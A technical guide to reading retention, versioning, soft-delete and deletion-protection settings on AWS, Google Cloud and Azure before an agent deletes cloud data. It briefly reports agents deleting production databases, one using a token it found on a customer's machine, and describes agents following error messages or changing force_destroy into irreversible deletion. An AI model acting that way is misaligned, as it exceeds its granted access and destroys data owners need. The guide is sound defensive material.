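# Checking cloud retention, versioning and deletion protection through provider APIs before an agent deletes

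## What a cloud deletion removes, and what can keep the data

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure rent out storage, servers and databases. Programs create, resize and delete these resources by sending requests over the internet to the provider's API (application programming interface), and the provider's software carries them out. A delete request, much like any other, names a target and carries credentials, usually a key or token that ties the request to an identity with certain permissions. The provider checks whether that identity may delete the target, but not whether anyone still needs the data.

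An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which for cloud work are the provider's command line and API. A server that became generally available in May 2026 lets a coding agent call any AWS API through a single tool, within the permissions the customer has set (AWS, 2026). Google Cloud offers agents a tool server for its virtual machines that includes both `create_instance` and `delete_instance`. An agent that finds a credential can also act without an official tool. Agents have already deleted production databases at the course community DataTalks.Club in February 2026 and at a customer of the hosting company Railway that April. Abdelwahab recounts in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent in the Railway case used a token it had found on the customer's machine.

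Before a call like that, it is useful to ask what will survive if this call deletes this target with these credentials, how long it will survive, and who can restore it. Asking only whether there is a backup is too vague, because a bucket (a named container for stored files, which the providers call objects) may be safe from one delete command and not from another. A restorable copy also helps little if the only person allowed to restore it is away until after it expires. Much of the answer depends on settings that a program can look up first.

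### Calls that read and calls that change

A read call is an API request that reports a setting and changes nothing. On Google Cloud, `gcloud projects describe` followed by a project's name prints the project's details, including whether it is active or awaiting deletion. Replacing `describe` with `delete` in that command shuts down the project and everything in it, as Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects* explains. For a single server, `gcloud compute instances describe` returns a `deletionProtection` field set to true or false. Google Cloud's *Prevent accidental VM deletion* gives this check as the way to find out whether a delete request would fail. A read call doesn't harm data even if it is sent to the wrong target, so an agent can make several before a delete call without putting the data at risk.

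A web request's method doesn't reliably show whether the request only reads data or also changes it. By convention, GET fetches something, DELETE removes it and POST submits something. But on Azure, the operation that lists the access keys of a storage account (Azure's grouping of storage containers) uses POST even though it only reads, because whoever holds the keys has complete access to the data. Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* warns that a read-only lock on the account therefore blocks this operation. A filter that lets an agent send only GET requests would block it too. Although the operation itself changes nothing, an agent that has used it to get the keys can then delete every file in the account.

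### Three kinds of safeguard

Some safeguards block the deletion, some keep the deleted item for a time, and some keep a separate copy. People call all of them "protection", which causes a good deal of confusion.

Deletion protection is a setting on a server, database or other resource that makes the provider reject delete requests. Azure has a more general version called a management lock. A CanNotDelete lock lets authorised users read and modify a resource but not delete it, even if their permissions would otherwise allow it. An object lock similarly prevents a stored file from being permanently deleted until a set date passes or someone lifts a hold.

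When a Google server has `deletionProtection: true`, a delete request will fail, but the flag does not affect whether the server could be recovered after a deletion. Any identity with the `compute.instances.create` permission can reset the flag, so an agent that can build servers can probably unprotect them as well. If the agent then deletes the server, the earlier protection does not create a copy to restore from.

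Retention lets a deletion go through but keeps the data recoverable. The most common form is soft delete, which keeps a deleted item restorable for a set period called the retention window. Google Cloud turns it on by default for new storage buckets. The default window is seven days, and the customer can extend it to as much as 90 days or set it to zero to turn soft delete off. Soft delete doesn't stop an agent from deleting a file. Once the file is deleted, nobody can read it, so an application that depends on it breaks immediately, but anyone with the right permission can restore it during the window. Object versioning, another form of retention, is a bucket setting that keeps earlier copies of an object when someone overwrites or deletes it.

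A separate copy does not block a delete call or preserve the original. If an owner copies a bucket every night to a second bucket in another project, a deletion at noon still succeeds, and any data added since the last copy is lost. Unlike data kept by retention, though, the copy survives whatever happens to the original or its project. A manual snapshot also counts as a separate copy, because it is made on request and exists independently of the resource. An automated backup may not count, because the provider makes it on a schedule and ties it to the resource's lifecycle, so it may be deleted along with the resource.

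AWS's storage service, S3, keeps earlier versions of a locked object, and its response to a delete request depends on whether the request names one. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, a request that names a particular version gets an Access Denied error, while a request that names no version gets a success code. In the second case, S3 adds a delete marker, which hides the object from ordinary reads but leaves the locked version in place. A success code therefore doesn't prove that the data is gone, and an application may stop finding its file even though the object is locked.

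A resource can also be protected from deletion while its backups are not. Deletion protection on a Cloud SQL instance (Google's managed database server) stops anyone from deleting the instance, but Google Cloud's *Prevent deletion of an instance* lists deleting a backup among the actions the setting does not prevent.

### The containment chain

Cloud resources sit inside other resources, and each provider has its own names for the levels.

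| Level | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole customer | organisation | organisation, divided into folders | management group |
| Unit that holds resources | account | project | subscription, divided into resource groups |
| Resource | bucket, server, database | bucket, server, database | storage account, server, database |
| Contents | objects, disks, records | objects, disks, records | containers and their objects, disks, records |

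Each level of this chain inherits permissions from the level above. According to Google Cloud, a user with the Folder Admin role on a folder has the same role on every project inside it, so a credential issued near the top can give access to many resources. Deleting a parent also deletes its children, and a safeguard set on a child often doesn't prevent this.

In compliance mode, the strictest lock S3 offers, no user can delete a locked object version before its retention date or shorten the retention period. This includes the root user, who has full control of the account. But AWS notes that someone can still delete the object early by deleting the AWS account that holds it. Google's soft delete has a similar limit: once someone deletes a project, soft delete can no longer restore the buckets or objects in it. Deletion protection on a Cloud SQL instance doesn't protect it when someone deletes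 its project, nor does it stop Google from deleting an instance that it has suspended over unpaid bills.

This is only a tendency, and Azure has an exception. If one resource in a resource group has a delete lock, an attempt to delete the group fails and Azure deletes none of its resources. However, the lock does not block cancellation of the whole subscription. In that case, Azure first deactivates the resources and permanently deletes them only after a waiting period.

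A lien blocks the deletion of a Google Cloud project until someone removes it, and Google Cloud recommends placing one on projects whose storage matters. For Oracle databases that run inside Google Cloud, the provider adds liens automatically, and Oracle's *Deleting Google Cloud Projects* says project owners must remove the lien on each such resource before deleting the project.

So a reassuring result from checking a bucket applies only to deleting the bucket or something inside it. An agent about to delete the whole project needs to check again at the project level. It also needs to find out what else the project holds, since the name may not make that clear. In a new arrangement that AWS is releasing to a limited number of customers, a "project" contains a single account, and AWS says that one project can span both the development and production environments of an application. Someone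 who asks an agent to clear out the development environment by closing that account would lose the production environment too.

An agent cannot delete every parent resource. According to AWS, its command line can close a member account (one that belongs to an organisation), but only the root user can close a standalone account, and only while signed in to the web console.

### Managing a resource and changing the data in it

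A deletion can also bypass a safeguard without acting on the parent. Providers divide their operations into a control plane, for managing resources, and a data plane, for using them. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* puts creating, describing, updating, deleting and listing resources in the control plane. Creating a storage bucket is therefore a control-plane operation, while putting a file into the bucket or fetching one from it is a data-plane operation. In Azure, control-plane requests all go to one central address, `management.azure.com` for most customers, while data-plane requests go to an address specific to the storage account or database.

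Azure's management locks apply only to the control plane. Azure has two similarly named operations that delete a file share (a network folder kept in a storage account), and a lock on the account blocks only one of them. The control-plane operation, File Shares - Delete, fails, but the data-plane operation, Delete Share, succeeds. Microsoft recommends using the control-plane operation, but the lock can't stop a caller who uses the other one.

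This gap is wider for databases. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* notes that a lock against deleting a database does not prevent users from deleting its data through queries. Even a read-only lock on an Azure SQL server lets users create, update and delete the data inside. A delete lock can therefore remain in place while every row is deleted, which most owners would consider losing the database.

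Data-plane access may also use separate credentials, such as the username and password of a database server. An agent that has only those credentials can empty every table but has no cloud permissions, so it can't make the read calls that would show whether a backup exists. It should then treat recoverability as unknown, whatever it has heard about the company's backups.

Some safeguards cover both planes. For example, Google Cloud Storage's soft delete applies to deleted buckets and to individual objects deleted from a bucket. The safeguard should match the operation, and a setting's name is rarely enough to tell whether it does.

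### Who can restore, and until when

Permission to delete a resource is often separate from permission to restore it. On Google Cloud, shutting down a project requires `resourcemanager.projects.delete`, and restoring it requires `resourcemanager.projects.undelete`. An agent whose role includes only the first permission can shut down a project but can't restore it.

The time available to restore data may also be shorter than advertised. A deleted Google project stays restorable for 30 days, but Google Cloud warns that some services delete their data sooner and that Cloud Storage resources may be deleted after seven. If an agent mistakenly deletes a project containing a bucket with the longest soft-delete window, 90 days, that window no longer applies, because soft delete can't restore anything from a deleted project. The only prudent restore deadline (the date and time at which the retention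 window ends) for the bucket's files is then day seven. If someone restores the project on day ten, it may come back without the files. The owner would also have to reconnect billing by hand and might wait up to 36 hours for some services to work fully again.

A closed AWS account has a longer recovery window, 90 days, but more conditions apply. The owner has to ask AWS Support to reopen it, and the request must come from the root user or, if the account belonged to an organisation, from the organisation's management account. The owner must also pay any outstanding balance within 30 days of the closure, so an unpaid invoice can rule out reopening well before the 90 days are up. An agent with the right credentials can close a member account with one command, but reopening it takes a person with a different login. An agent that tells its user only that the account is "recoverable for 90 days"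 leaves out these conditions.

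## Reading whether object versioning is on, and what a delete then does

An agent about to delete a file from an S3 bucket can find out with one read call whether the bucket keeps earlier versions. The command is `aws s3api get-bucket-versioning --bucket` followed by the bucket's name, and it sends the request `GET /?versioning` to the bucket's address. AWS's *GetBucketVersioning* gives three possible answers:

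- `<Status>Enabled</Status>`, if versioning is on.
- `<Status>Suspended</Status>`, if someone has turned it off.
- An empty `VersioningConfiguration` element with no `Status` inside it, if nobody has ever set versioning on the bucket.

The empty answer is easy to misread. It arrives with the same success code as the other two, and a program has nothing in it to compare. A script that treats every answer except `Suspended` as safe will class an unprotected bucket as protected. A script that looks up `Status` without allowing for its absence will crash, and an agent may put the crash down to a network fault and carry on. At a terminal the agent may see only a blank line, as if the command had found nothing to report. In fact the blank is a definite answer, and the worst of the three, because a delete in that bucket is permanent. The safe rule is to count versioning as on only when `Status`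 is exactly `Enabled`. (An access-denied error is a different matter, and means that the agent doesn't know.)

The same response shows whether the bucket uses MFA Delete, which requires a code from the owner's authentication device before anyone can change the versioning state or permanently delete a version. The request also accepts an `x-amz-expected-bucket-owner` header containing an account number, and S3 rejects the request if a different account owns the bucket. Delete requests accept the same header, so an agent can include it in both requests to ensure that the check and the deletion reach the intended account.

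### One object, three outcomes

If an agent sends a DELETE request for `report.csv` without specifying a version, the result depends on the bucket's versioning state, according to AWS's *DeleteObject*.

If nobody ever set versioning, S3 erases the file and nothing can bring it back.

If versioning is on, S3 adds a delete marker, as it does for a locked object. The content stays in the bucket as a noncurrent (earlier) version, while ordinary reads return a 404 "not found" error. The DELETE response includes the marker's version ID in the `x-amz-version-id` header. An agent should record this ID so that the marker can be removed, which makes the object visible again.

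If versioning is suspended, the effect of a delete depends on when the file was uploaded. S3 gives each object uploaded while versioning is on a unique version ID. Objects uploaded during a suspension, or before versioning was first turned on, have the ID `null`. When a suspended bucket receives a plain DELETE for a file whose version ID is `null`, S3 replaces that version with a delete marker. The marker has no content, so the null version's content is lost, as AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets* notes. If the file has a unique version ID instead, S3 removes nothing and only adds the marker.

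| Answer to the versioning query | Version ID of the file | What a plain DELETE does | Is the content still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Enabled` | real | adds a delete marker | yes |
| `Enabled` | `null` | adds a delete marker | yes, with a caveat below |
| `Suspended` | real | adds a delete marker | yes |
| `Suspended` | `null` | replaces the file with a delete marker | no |
| empty | `null` | erases the file | no |

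The case in the fourth row is misleading because it looks the same as a harmless delete. The agent gets a success code, a marker appears in the bucket, and reads return 404. An agent that takes the marker as proof that the file is recoverable will misinform its user.

A file's null version can also be older than its other versions. Suppose someone uploaded `report.csv` before versioning was turned on, replaced it while versioning was on, and then suspended versioning. By the same rule, a plain DELETE erases the original and keeps the replacement.

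The caveat on the second row comes from a conflict in AWS's documentation. *Troubleshooting versioning* states that a plain DELETE cannot permanently delete an object in a bucket with versioning on, but later states that such a request can remove objects with a null version ID. The *DeleteObject* reference describes that loss only for suspended buckets. In NSPCC's *The gw deletes a null object in versioned bucket from NeoFS* (2022), a bug report about storage software that imitates S3, a developer's test also found that Amazon kept the null version. S3 therefore probably keeps it, but copying an important file elsewhere before deleting it is an easy precaution.

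### Checking the object as well as the bucket

In a suspended bucket, the bucket's versioning status doesn't settle whether a particular file will survive a delete. The agent also needs the file's version ID, which it can get from `aws s3api list-object-versions` with the file's name as the `--prefix`. This command calls the ListObjectVersions operation, which returns each version's ID, size, modification time and `IsLatest` field (true for the current version), and lists delete markers separately. In a sample listing from AWS, the oldest version of `index.html` has the ID `null` and later versions have real IDs, so someone evidently uploaded the page before turning versioning on.

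Calling `ListObjectVersions` requires the `s3:ListBucketVersions` permission, and an administrator who guesses the permission from the operation's name may leave it out. The call returns at most 1,000 keys at a time, and AWS's *ListObjectVersions* explains that `IsTruncated` is true when there are more to fetch. An agent that reads only the first page of a large bucket has checked only part of it. A prefix matches the beginning of a name, so asking about `report.csv` also returns `report.csv.old`.

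Someone may overwrite the file between the check and the deletion. To guard against this, the agent can copy the file's ETag (an identifier that S3 assigns to the file's content) from the listing into an `If-Match` header on the delete request. If the file's ETag has changed, S3 returns an error and deletes nothing.

Turning versioning on just before a delete is risky if nobody has enabled it on the bucket before. AWS's *PutBucketVersioning* recommends waiting 15 minutes after first enabling versioning before sending any PUT or DELETE request, because the change takes time to spread through S3. Meanwhile, reads of newly written objects may fail with 404 errors. It is safest to assume that a delete sent during those 15 minutes could still be permanent, even if the versioning query already returns `Enabled`. Turning versioning on also changes someone's bucket and adds storage charges for every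 version kept, so the agent should ask first.

### Deletes that name a version

Versioning protects against plain deletes. If a DELETE request includes a version ID, S3 permanently erases that version whether versioning is on or suspended. On the command line the only difference is one extra option:

`aws s3api delete-object --bucket my-bucket --key report.csv --version-id ID`

This is also the command for undoing a plain delete. Given the delete marker's ID, it removes the marker and brings the file back, but given the ID of the file's own version, it destroys the content the agent was trying to restore. S3 returns the header `x-amz-delete-marker: true` if the deleted item was a marker, but only after the deletion. An agent should therefore first confirm in the version listing that the ID belongs to a delete marker.

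Copying the old version back into the bucket under the same name is a safer way to restore it, because copying removes nothing. AWS's *Lifecycle configuration elements* recommends this for buckets with lifecycle rules, which automatically delete or move objects after a set time. After someone removes the current version, S3's lifecycle system can take a while to register the change, and in the meantime a rule may erase the noncurrent version they were trying to recover.

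Bulk deletions are worse, because a program can collect version IDs and erase them in one step. AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* includes a Python function that erases an object and all its versions. The function selects versions by prefix, so running it on `report.csv` would also erase every version of `report.csv.old`. An agent that uses this code should check that each version's full object name matches the target before deleting anything.

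A plain DELETE needs `s3:DeleteObject`, while a DELETE that names a version also needs `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`. In a bucket with versioning on, an agent with only the first permission can hide files but can't erase them. It also can't remove its own delete markers, so a mistaken delete stays in effect until someone with more rights removes the marker or the old version is copied back into place. That seems a good tradeoff for most agents. But the administrator must also withhold `s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration`, because an identity that can write lifecycle rules can have S3 erase the files.

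### How lifecycle rules set the real retention window

When versioning is on, S3 keeps noncurrent versions until someone deletes them or a lifecycle rule expires them. Many owners set such a rule because they pay for every stored version. In the rule, `NoncurrentVersionExpiration` contains a `NoncurrentDays` value, which is the number of days a version stays noncurrent before S3 permanently deletes it. An agent can read the bucket's rules with `aws s3api get-bucket-lifecycle-configuration`. If one of them includes `NoncurrentVersionExpiration`, a deleted file can be restored only for that number of days.

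S3 starts counting when a newer version or a delete marker takes the file's place. It adds the number of days in the rule and rounds the result up to the next midnight UTC.

Suppose the rule allows three days and an agent deletes `report.csv` at 18:30 UTC on Friday 9 October 2026. Three days later is Monday 12 October at 18:30, which rounds up to a restore deadline of midnight UTC at the start of Tuesday 13 October. Colleagues in London who find the file missing on Monday morning have the whole working day to restore it. In San Francisco, the deadline is 5 p.m. on Monday. With a one-day rule, the deadline would have been midnight UTC at the start of Sunday, before anyone in either office was back at work.

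"Friday evening" also needs a time zone. 18:30 on Friday in San Francisco is 01:30 on Saturday in UTC, so the deadline for a deletion at that moment is the start of Wednesday 14 October in UTC, one day later than for a deletion on Friday in UTC. An agent should compute the deadline in UTC and give it to the user in local time.

Lifecycle rules run in the background, and AWS notes that a rule can take some days to empty a bucket. S3 may therefore keep the version past its deadline, but nobody should rely on that.

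Earlier copies of the same file have earlier deadlines. Suppose a script had overwritten `report.csv` with damaged data at 10:00 UTC on Wednesday 7 October, two days before the agent deleted it. The good copy became noncurrent on Wednesday, so its deadline is midnight at the start of Sunday. The damaged copy became noncurrent on Friday and lasts until Tuesday. On Monday morning, the bucket may hold only the damaged copy.

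Other settings in the rule can lengthen the window or make the rule irrelevant. A rule with `NewerNoncurrentVersions` set to 2 keeps the two newest noncurrent versions whatever their age, which would have saved the good copy in this example. A rule may cover only objects with a certain prefix, tag or size, and a rule whose status is `Disabled` has no effect. A bucket can have up to 1,000 rules, so the agent has to find those that match the file it is about to delete and take the earliest deadline among them.

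### Emptying a bucket in order to delete it

Versioning gives the least protection when an agent deletes a whole bucket. S3 deletes a bucket only if it is empty, and noncurrent versions and delete markers count as contents, so the agent must delete those first.

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove an old bucket that has versioning on. The agent runs `aws s3 rm` with the `--recursive` option, and S3 puts a delete marker on every file. An ordinary listing then shows nothing, but when the agent tries to delete the bucket, it gets a `BucketNotEmpty` error. *Terraform HOWTO* (2017) reproduces the full error message, which ends with "You must delete all versions in the bucket."

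At this point every file with a kept version is still recoverable, but none will be if the agent follows the instruction in the error message. A language model that treats an error as an obstacle to clear will tend to follow it, and the step that destroys the data will look like routine cleanup. The agent should instead list the versions, tell the user what they contain and ask whether anyone needs them.

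Tools for clearing the error differ in whether they delete older versions. `aws s3 rb --force` deletes a bucket and all its files if versioning has never been on. With versioning on, it does not delete older versions, so the bucket deletion fails, as AWS's *Deleting a general purpose bucket* explains. The "Empty" button in AWS's web console deletes every version, including in suspended buckets. AWS's *Emptying a general purpose bucket* warns that this cannot be undone and may also delete files added while the process runs. AWS's *Why can't I delete my S3 bucket using the Amazon S3 console* suggests lifecycle rules that expire current versions after one day and permanently delete previous versions one day after that, which leaves some time to cancel the rules.

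Many teams manage buckets through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Its bucket resource has a setting called `force_destroy`, which is false by default, so Terraform fails to destroy a bucket that still has contents. The plan, a preview that Terraform prints beforehand, doesn't warn of this failure. In *Terraform HOWTO*, the plan shows one resource to destroy, and the error appears only when Terraform carries the plan out, so a plan without errors doesn't show that the bucket is empty.

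When `force_destroy` is true, Terraform deletes all the objects in a bucket so that it can delete the bucket without an error. *Teaching Terraform from the Ground Up* quotes Terraform's documentation as saying that this includes locked objects and that "These objects are not recoverable," though a compliance-mode lock should still hold. The setting belongs to Terraform, not S3, so no AWS read call will show it. An agent has to look for it in the Terraform files and state before running `terraform destroy`. The agent should be especially wary of changing the setting to true to get past a `BucketNotEmpty` error.

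Tools of this kind can also turn versioning off without anyone asking for it. Pulumi, a similar tool, treats a bucket's versioning setting as a separate resource, and according to Pulumi's *BucketVersioning* (2026), deleting that resource suspends versioning on the bucket. If an agent removed that entry from the code because it looked redundant, every later upload would have a null version ID, and a plain DELETE would erase those files.

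AWS can't restore a deleted bucket. If the bucket's name was in the shared global namespace, another customer may take the name and start receiving requests meant for the old bucket. AWS therefore recommends emptying an unused bucket and keeping it, although emptying it destroys the same data as deleting it would.

### The same check on Google Cloud and Azure

On Google Cloud Storage, `gcloud storage buckets describe` prints a bucket's settings, including `versioning_enabled`. As on S3, an agent should treat versioning as on only if the value is explicitly `true`. To list the versions of each file, an agent can run `gcloud storage ls --all-versions`, which prints each name followed by `#` and a generation number, Google's equivalent of a version ID.

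Google doesn't use delete markers. When versioning is on and a request deletes a file without giving its generation number, the live version becomes noncurrent. If the request does give the number, the file is permanently deleted, even if it is the live version, unless the bucket has soft delete, according to Google Cloud's *Object Versioning*. Google's batch deletion service has a required true-or-false setting. Google Cloud warns that if it is true, the job permanently deletes both live and noncurrent objects, again unless the bucket has soft delete.

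S3 and Google Cloud handle deletes differently after versioning has been turned off. Suppose an owner uploads a file while versioning is on and later turns it off, and an agent then deletes the file. On S3, the file has a real version ID, so S3 keeps it behind a delete marker. Google Cloud permanently deletes it unless soft delete is on. Both providers keep any noncurrent versions that existed before the delete.

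Azure calls its stored files blobs and sets versioning for a whole storage account. The command `az storage account blob-service-properties show` returns the account's settings, including `isVersioningEnabled`. An agent must not confuse `show` with `update`, which changes the settings. When versioning is on, a plain delete makes the current version a previous one, again without a marker. Deleting a specific version removes it, though soft delete may keep it for a time.

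Azure also separates the permissions. According to Microsoft's *Blob versioning*, the built-in role Storage Blob Data Contributor can delete the current version of a blob, but only Storage Blob Data Owner can delete a previous one. An agent with the Contributor role can therefore delete a versioned file but can't erase its history. After someone turns versioning off, existing versions remain, but later overwrites no longer save the previous data. An agent should assume that a file deleted after that point is also lost unless soft delete is on.

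| | Amazon S3 | Google Cloud Storage | Azure Blob Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versioning applies to | a bucket | a bucket | a storage account |
| Setting that shows it is on | `Status` is `Enabled` | `versioning_enabled` is `true` | `isVersioningEnabled` is `true` |
| Plain delete, versioning on | adds a delete marker | live version becomes noncurrent | current version becomes a previous version |
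| Delete that names a version | erases it | erases it unless soft delete is on | erases it unless soft delete is on |

Deleting a container (Azure's equivalent of a bucket) is more dangerous than deleting an S3 bucket, because Azure allows it while files are still inside and doesn't return the "not empty" error that could stop an agent on S3. Microsoft states that versioning can't help recover a deleted container or storage account, and Google warns that versioning doesn't protect against the deletion of a bucket.

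Providers may also count the days in a lifecycle rule from different starting points. The database company SingleStore set an Azure rule to delete previous versions after seven days, then deleted some test files late on 16 August 2024. It expected the versions to last until 23 August, but they were gone by the morning of 22 August, less than six days after the deletion. SingleStore's *Lessons Learned From Using Azure Versioning and Soft-Delete* concludes that Azure counts from when a version was created, whereas S3 counts from when a newer version or delete marker replaces it. This is one company's test, but if the conclusion is right, a file written a year ago and deleted today would have seven days left under an S3 rule and could disappear the next time the Azure rule runs. Azure's version IDs are timestamps of when each version was written, so an agent can work out a version's age from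 the listing, and it should use the earlier of the two possible deadlines.

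## Soft-delete windows: how long deleted storage can be restored

On Google Cloud and Azure, deleting a specific version is permanent unless soft delete is on, so to know what it can undo, an agent needs to check the soft-delete window as well as versioning. One read call to either provider returns the window's current length, which applies to the next deletion but may be wrong for anything already deleted. On S3, the lifecycle rules for noncurrent versions set the effective window.

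### Reading Google's soft-delete policy

This command prints the policy of one bucket:

`gcloud storage buckets describe gs://my-bucket --format="default(soft_delete_policy)"`

A program that calls the API directly can send a GET request for the bucket with `?fields=softDeletePolicy` at the end of the address, as Google Cloud's *Set and manage soft delete policies* shows. The policy has two fields. In Classmethod's *Google Cloud Storageのバケットソフト削除を試してみる*, a test by a Japanese cloud consultancy, they looked like this for a bucket with a one-week window:

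```
"effectiveTime": "2024-11-24T18:44:55.314000+00:00",
"retentionDurationSeconds": "604800"
```

The `retentionDurationSeconds` field gives the retention window. The value here, 604,800 seconds, is seven days, which is both the default and the shortest window Google allows. The longest is 90 days, and 0 means that soft delete is off. The API returns the number as a string, and many programming languages, including Python, treat any non-empty string as true. A Python script that only tests whether the field has a value will report that soft delete is on even when the value is `"0"`. The script should convert the string to a number and check that it is greater than zero.

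An agent should check each bucket's soft-delete policy through the API, because the default may not apply. Google turned soft delete on for all existing buckets in March 2024, but it charges for the data it keeps, and some owners have turned the feature off. Instaclustr, a NetApp service that runs databases for other companies, announced that it would disable soft delete on every Google bucket created for its platform because of the extra cost. An organisation can also change the default for new buckets.

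Google updates the policy's `effectiveTime` field only when someone increases the duration, according to Google Cloud's *Buckets*. Reducing the duration leaves the field unchanged, so it may not be the date of the policy's last change. HexDocs' *GoogleApi.Storage.V1.Model.BucketSoftDeletePolicy*, the documentation of a client library, defines it as the time from which the policy "or one with a greater retention" was effective. Anything deleted since `effectiveTime` therefore has at least the number of days that the policy now shows, and possibly more.

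### Working out the restore deadline

Google keeps a deleted object for the duration that was in force when someone deleted it. Later changes to the policy don't affect it. The formula is:

**restore deadline = time of deletion + window in force at that time**

Suppose a bucket has a 30-day soft-delete window, and an agent deletes `january.csv` at 09:00 UTC on 1 October 2026. On 5 October an administrator cuts the window to seven days. The agent deletes `february.csv` the next morning.

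| File | Deleted (UTC) | Window in force | Restore deadline (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `january.csv` | 1 October, 09:00 | 30 days | 31 October, 09:00 |
| `february.csv` | 6 October, 09:00 | 7 days | 13 October, 09:00 |

On 14 October, `february.csv` is gone, but `january.csv` can be restored for another 17 days. The policy now shows seven days, so an agent that applied it to both files would wrongly conclude that `january.csv` had expired on 8 October.

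Increasing the window causes a worse mistake. Suppose the administrator had raised it from seven days to 30 on 5 October. The deadline for restoring `january.csv` would still be 8 October, but an agent relying on the current policy would tell the owner that there was time until the end of the month. In this case the agent could detect the problem from `effectiveTime`, which would show 5 October, after the deletion. Because the increase doesn't extend the deadline for files already deleted, an agent that has deleted something by mistake should restore it rather than lengthen the window.

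Once the deletion has happened, the agent doesn't need the formula. When someone deletes an object from a bucket with soft delete on, Google records two times on it, `softDeleteTime` and `hardDeleteTime`, as Google Cloud's *Package google.storage.v2* explains. The second is the restore deadline. Ordinary listings leave out soft-deleted objects, but this command includes them:

`gcloud storage ls gs://my-bucket/** --soft-deleted`

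The equivalent API request lists the bucket's objects with `softDeleted=true`, and the Google Cloud object format has a field for each of the two times. Before a deletion, an agent can use the formula to tell its user what to expect. Afterwards, it can read `hardDeleteTime` and report that value.

Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* states that nobody can permanently delete a soft-deleted object before its soft-delete window ends, and that lifecycle rules don't affect such objects. A second careless delete command therefore can't destroy what the first one left recoverable, unless it deletes the whole project.

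Turning off soft delete doesn't shorten the time left to restore objects already deleted, but it may get in the way of a restore. Google Cloud's *Disable soft delete* says that the bucket keeps its soft-deleted objects until their original retention duration ends. But according to Google Cloud's *Objects*, a restore request fails with the error `SoftDeletePolicyRequired` if the bucket has no soft-delete policy, so someone would probably have to turn soft delete back on first. An agent that gets this error shouldn't report the data as lost. The error for an object whose restore window has passed is 404 `notFound`.

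### The first thirty seconds after a change

A change to the soft-delete policy can take up to 30 seconds to reach all of Cloud Storage. Until then the old settings still apply, even though the new value is readable immediately.

Suppose an agent finds that a bucket has soft delete off. It sets a seven-day window, reads the policy back, sees `604800` seconds and deletes a folder of old reports, all within five seconds. The reports may be permanently gone even though the setting was correct, because the new policy may not have taken effect yet. Google Cloud gives this same case as an example of what can go wrong during that delay.

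Soft delete adds storage charges, so the agent should ask the owner before turning it on. After turning it on, the agent should wait at least 30 seconds, and waiting a full minute adds little delay. It can then delete one unimportant file and confirm that the file appears in the soft-deleted listing before deleting the rest.

Someone else may have changed the policy just before the agent read it. The `updated` field shows when the bucket's settings or permissions last changed. If that was less than 30 seconds ago, the agent should wait and read the policy again.

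The delay also matters when an owner wants data gone. Google recommends waiting at least 30 seconds after disabling soft delete before starting a bulk delete, so that the data is permanently erased. An agent asked to reduce a storage bill could follow this advice and leave nothing to restore. If it left soft delete on, the charges would still stop, but one retention window later, and the files could be restored until then. The cost of this protection is modest. Google estimates that a seven-day window costs about $460 in total for a bucket with 100,000 GB of deletions over a year.

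### When versioning is also on

When versioning and soft delete are both on in Google Cloud, a plain delete only makes the live object noncurrent. The soft-delete window begins when someone or a lifecycle rule deletes that noncurrent version, which then becomes soft-deleted.

Suppose a lifecycle rule removes noncurrent versions after 30 days and the soft-delete window is seven days. A file that an agent deletes on 1 October stays noncurrent until about 31 October and then soft-deleted until about 7 November, so the owner has roughly 37 days to restore it. The soft-delete window that applies is the one in force on 31 October, when the rule removes the noncurrent version. If an administrator turns soft delete off on 15 October, the owner loses the last seven days, even though the agent deleted the file before the change.

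If the agent's delete request gives the live object's generation number, the object skips the noncurrent stage and the owner has only the seven-day soft-delete window to restore it. *Package google.storage.v2* is confusing on this point. It says that a deletion is permanent if versioning is off, the request gives a generation, or soft delete is off. Taken literally, this means soft delete would never help in a bucket without versioning. But the next sentence says that an object deleted from a bucket with a soft-delete policy becomes soft-deleted, and the overview in Google Cloud's *Soft delete* agrees.

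The two stages can also make a recoverable file look lost. After a plain delete, the file doesn't appear in a listing with `--soft-deleted`, because it is noncurrent rather than soft-deleted. Restoring it from soft delete fails with the error `objectNotSoftDeleted`. The agent should look for the file with `--all-versions` before reporting it lost.

### What Google's soft delete doesn't cover

Soft delete can't restore anything from a deleted project, so Google suggests keeping copies of critical data in another project's bucket.

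Soft delete does cover a deleted bucket, but restoring one from the command line or through the JSON API (Google's main programming interface for storage) brings it back without its live objects. The restore takes three steps:

1. List the deleted buckets with `gcloud storage ls --buckets --soft-deleted --full`, which Google Cloud's *Use soft-deleted buckets* gives, and note the bucket's generation number.
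2. Restore the bucket with `gcloud storage restore gs://my-bucket#GENERATION`.
3. Restore its objects with `gcloud storage restore gs://my-bucket/** --async`, adding a range of deletion dates if only some should come back.

Google's web console can restore the bucket and its objects together. An agent that restores the bucket but not its objects is left with an empty bucket, and a script that checks only whether the bucket exists will report success. Nobody can list a deleted bucket's objects until the bucket is restored, so the agent should save a list of them before deleting.

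The bucket has its own `hardDeleteTime`, which is never earlier than the latest deadline among its soft-deleted objects but may be later than many of their deadlines. If the window was the same for both, a file that the agent deleted five days before deleting the bucket has a deadline five days earlier than the bucket's.

When an application fails because its bucket was deleted, an agent may create a new bucket with the same name to get the application running again. Google can't restore the old bucket until someone removes the new one.

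Google's soft delete has some smaller gaps. Programs can upload a large file in parts through Google's XML API (an older interface), and soft delete doesn't protect those parts. An agent that clears out unfinished uploads to free space should assume the parts can't be recovered. Rapid Bucket, one of Google's bucket types, doesn't support soft delete. If someone deletes a managed folder (a folder with its own access rules), soft delete won't restore those rules, and the owner may have to recreate them before anyone has permission to restore the files.

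### Restoring takes time and permissions

A large restore can take days, so it has to start well before the restore deadline. Google estimated in 2024 that a bulk restore handles about 10 million objects an hour, so a billion objects take around 100 hours. The restore may also take an hour or more to begin, according to Google Cloud's *Use soft-deleted objects*. With a seven-day (168-hour) window, the owner of a billion-object bucket has less than three days to notice the loss and start the restore. An agent about to delete a very large number of files should tell its user the latest time to start a restore, as well as the deadline itself.

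Restoring an object requires the `storage.objects.restore` and `storage.objects.create` permissions, and a bulk restore also requires `storage.buckets.restore`. An agent that can delete objects may have none of these permissions.

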